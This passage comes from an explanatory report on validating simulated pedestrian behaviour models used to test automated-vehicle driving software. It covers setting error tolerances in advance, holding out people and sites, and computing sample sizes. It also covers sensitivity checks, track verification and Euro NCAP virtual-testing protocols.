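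A developer could treat pedestrians the same way, by giving them a probability of not looking and adjusting it until simulated human drivers injure pedestrians as often as real ones do. Waymo's comparison figure for human drivers works out at one such crash in 2.9 million miles. But many combinations of pedestrian and driver behavior produce the same total. A simulation would match the record equally well if it had twice as many careless pedestrians and its drivers hit half as large a share of them. An automated vehicle that replaced those drivers would then meet twice as many careless pedestrians as it would on real roads.

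Some conclusions would hold even if a simulation greatly overstated the danger of traffic. Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. If the simulated traffic were ten times too dangerous, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often. But for a policy close to human performance, an error of that size would determine whether it appeared safer or less safe than human drivers.

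### Setting the standard in advance

A validation should start with a written statement of what the model is for and how much error the developer can accept. The developer of the two braking policies might write that the model will be used to compare them at zebra crossings with one pedestrian at a time, and that its acceptance rate for a 3-second gap must be within 5 percentage points of the rate among real pedestrians. Without such a statement, the developer may be tempted to look at the results and then choose a tolerance just wide enough for the model to pass.

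The tolerance for error need not be the same in both directions. Zhao and colleagues note that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, whereas a hazard that the simulation misses can be catastrophic. A developer estimating risk might therefore accept simulated pedestrians that are somewhat too bold but not ones that are too timid by the same amount. When the aim is to compare policies, however, the two errors can be equally harmful, as the flipped-ranking example shows.

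### Keeping people, places and vehicles back

The validation data must differ from the fitting data in the same ways that the test will. One person's decisions resemble each other, so the validation data must come from people who were not in the fitting data. They must also come from other places, because even ten thousand crossings at one junction cannot show how much junctions vary. Ruofeng Wang and colleagues list differences that a pedestrian model has to handle, including the number of lanes and the speed and density of traffic. A model fitted on single lanes in Leeds would have to predict crossings on a four-lane road, or in another country, before anybody used it there.

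Vehicle behaviours are the hardest to hold out for validation because most experiments include so few of them. A researcher could fit the model to cars that hold their speed or brake gently, then test its predictions of what people do when a car brakes late, creeps forward or stops and starts again. This comes closest to automated vehicle testing, where the simulated pedestrian encounters driving software written after the experiment with volunteers.

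Each new version of that software raises the problem again. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest working out which evidence a change affects, so that developers can redo only that part. The evidence for the pedestrian model still holds after a camera upgrade if the car moves as before, but not after a change in how the car brakes.

### Comparing more than averages

The comparison should cover the acceptance rate at each gap, the full spread of crossing initiation times, the smallest post-encroachment times (PETs), and how much individuals differ from one another. Comparing averages is not enough, because two very different sets of crossings can have the same average. If half of the volunteers start after 0.5 seconds and the rest after 4.5 seconds, a model in which everybody starts at 2.5 seconds has the right mean but doesn't match any of the volunteers.

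Validation should focus mostly on short gaps, because the CAVE produced a nearly correct average but three times the share of unsafe crossings. Existing data are also most limited for short gaps. On Schneider and colleagues' test track, people accepted 8 of 120 two-second gaps. That is about 7%, but even if all decisions were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Another 120 decisions involved five-second gaps, which nearly everyone accepted. Moving most of those trials to short gaps would have lost little information and given a more precise estimate of the acceptance rate that matters for safety.

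### The same task in both settings

The virtual and real settings should use the same crossing task and ideally the same people, as Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment did. Half of the people should start with the virtual version, so that practice does not favour either setting.

Pairing of this kind can greatly reduce the real testing needed when the paired results agree closely. *Sim2Val* (2025) recreated in simulation 138 real drives through junctions and recorded how close the automated vehicle came to other vehicles in each version. The real and simulated measurements correlated so strongly (0.995) that the 138 pairs gave as precise an estimate of real performance as 807 real drives alone.

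Simulation is unlikely to reduce the need for real encounters as much with pedestrians. A reconstructed car can follow nearly the same path as the original, but a simulated person cannot reproduce one individual's choice on one occasion when that individual might choose differently the next time. The reduction depends on the square of the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation would make 138 pairs only as informative as 184 real encounters.

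### How many decisions it takes

To claim that a simulator matches a street, the developer has to show that any difference between them is smaller than the tolerance. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a study with 50 decisions in each setting would miss a real difference between rates of 45% and 60% about two times in three.

The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. One has to rule out that the simulator's acceptance rate is 5 points or more too high, and the other that it is 5 points or more too low, each with a 5% risk of error. If the true rates are both p and the tolerance is δ, a 90% chance of passing both tests takes

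2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.645)² / δ²

independent decisions in each setting. The number 1.645 marks the point on the normal curve that only 5% of values exceed. It appears once for the 5% risk of wrongly claiming a match, and once because the two tests share the 10% risk of missing a true one. For rates near 45% and a tolerance of 5 points, the formula gives about 2,140.

The same kind of calculation covers the other claims a developer might want to make:

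| Claim | Independent decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Early braking raises acceptance from 50% to 60% | 515 for each style of braking |
| Two rates near 45% differ by less than 5 points | 2,140 in each setting |
| The same, when the true difference is 2 points | 4,700 in each setting |
| A risky choice occurs 1% of the time, to within half a point | 1,500 |
| Two rates near 1% differ by less than half a point | 8,600 in each setting |
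| A risky choice occurs once in 100,000 times, to within half that rate | 1.5 million |

Existing experiments are far smaller. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 3-second gaps about 3 percentage points less often in the CAVE than on the track, with 120 decisions in each. Under the two one-sided tests, the CAVE rate could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 8 points higher than the track rate, so the data cannot establish that the two rates match to within 5 points.

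The requirement of 2,140 decisions assumes that they are independent. If each person instead makes four decisions about the same gap, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the requirement rises to about 4,070 decisions from roughly 1,000 people in each setting, whereas Schneider and colleagues had 30 people.

### Why more simulation does not help

A large number of simulated decisions cannot make up for a shortage of human ones. Zhao and colleagues explain why by splitting the difference between a simulated and a real failure rate into three parts: chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the real sample, and the bias of the simulator. Running more simulations reduces only the first part.

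In their worked example, 17 of 500 real encounters (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) are near misses. They require 95% confidence that the true rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, and these data give 83%. When they double the simulated runs to 4,000, they get 102 near misses (2.55%) and the confidence rises to 91%. But most of that gain comes from the simulated rate rising by chance. If it had stayed at 2.25%, even an infinite number of simulated runs would have given only 85%, because the rate estimated from 500 real encounters is so uncertain.

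After the developer improves the simulator in the example, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and finally passes, with confidence just over 95%. But if a developer keeps adjusting a simulator until it agrees with the same 500 encounters, those encounters have become calibration data, and the final version should be tested on new ones. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a small real sample may be unrepresentative, in which case a simulator with the same error would pass.

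### Changing the model to see whether the verdict changes

Once the model has passed its checks, the developer can test whether the remaining uncertainty affects the result. One way is to refit the model to many random resamples of the original volunteers and repeat the test with each version. If the early-braking policy performs better with 195 of 200 versions, the result probably does not depend on the particular choice of volunteers.

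Resampling cannot correct a distortion that all the volunteers share, such as the effect of wearing a headset. The developer should therefore also shift the model in both directions, by as much as known comparisons between virtual and real crossings suggest. For example, the developer might halve or double the model's probability of accepting a 2-second gap, or delay every start by half a second.

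It is also worth repeating the test with a different kind of model, such as one in which people respond to looming instead of distance. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they match reality, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out about simulators. For example, Pekkanen and colleagues' accumulation model and Yueyang Wang and colleagues' learned model are based on the same headset data, so they could easily share the same mistake.

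If a plausible change reverses the verdict, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend leaving it unresolved. The developer still learns what to measure next. In the example of the two policies, that would be the ratio of bold to hesitant pedestrians, and work on anything else would be wasted until that ratio was measured.

### Predicting what happens on a track

A final check is to record the prediction and then test it with a real vehicle and a dummy. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did something close to this at a test site in California. In their simulator, an automated car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed at 1 metre per second and paused on the way. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far it walked before pausing and how long it paused. They then repeated selected cases with a dummy on a physical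 copy of the junction.

On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one collision, and the other 37.5% were false alarms. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track and 6.7% were not. These missed dangers may matter more than the false alarms, despite their lower rate, because safe results can be far more common. If the same rates held in a test of 10,000 encounters, of which 100 looked unsafe in simulation, about 63 of those 100 would be unsafe in reality, but so would about 660 of the 9,900 that looked safe. The rates probably would not hold, because the researchers picked particular cases for the track, but the example shows why a check needs to include cases that looked safe in simulation.

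Euro NCAP now does this kind of check routinely. Under its *Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* protocol (2025), a manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own physical tests, then uses the simulation to predict the car's performance across a grid of conditions. Euro NCAP picks some of the conditions at random and tests them physically. If one prediction in ten is wrong, ten random picks have a 65% chance of catching at least one error. The current protocol, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), also uses verification tests to check predictions, and it covers pedestrians. In one of the *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the dummy crosses at 8 km/h, a slow run.

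The same routine could test a pedestrian model if people replaced the dummy. Modellers could publish predicted acceptance rates for 50 combinations of gap, speed and braking, and an independent laboratory could pick ten at random and test them on new volunteers. The volunteers could signal their decisions with a step, as participants did in Garching, provided the predictions were for stepping rather than walking.

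### Whether anybody could meet such a standard

One objection is that no model will ever meet all of these requirements. Recruiting 1,000 people for each setting would cost far more than any crossing experiment so far, and collecting the 1.5 million decisions needed for a one-in-100,000 behaviour looks infeasible. Zhao and colleagues accept that testing alone cannot demonstrate extremely high reliability. A standard that nobody can meet might push developers back to scripted pedestrians, which are worse but are not held to it.

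Recordings could supply many of the missing frequencies, and collecting enough encounters this way is more feasible than through experiments. At the Leeds cameras' rate of about 40 usable encounters a day, one site would take about a century to record 1.5 million, but 100 sites would take about a year. Fleets of automated vehicles also already pass enormous numbers of pedestrians.

A developer can make useful claims without the strictest evidence. If the pedestrian model moves only in ways a human could, the developer can claim to have found and repaired particular faults. If the model also responds correctly to braking, the developer can say which of two driving policies is better when the difference is large. Neither claim establishes how often the car will hit somebody, and a safety case that presented either as if it did would be misleading.

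When the frequency of a behaviour is unknown, a validation can also assume a pessimistic value. If nobody in 2,973 recorded crossings did something reckless, its true frequency is unlikely to be above one in 1,000. In the importance-sampling example, that frequency gives 20 collisions per million encounters. If the limit is 50, the policy passes at that frequency and at any lower one. The argument holds only if the recorded crossings resemble those in the test and the simulation correctly estimates how often the car hits people who behave this way.

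If the limit is 10, the policy fails under the pessimistic assumption, though it might pass with better data. The developer can then collect those data or make the car depend less on them. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h, for example, roughly halves the distance the car needs to stop. Fewer pedestrian actions then lead to a collision, so it matters less how often they occur.
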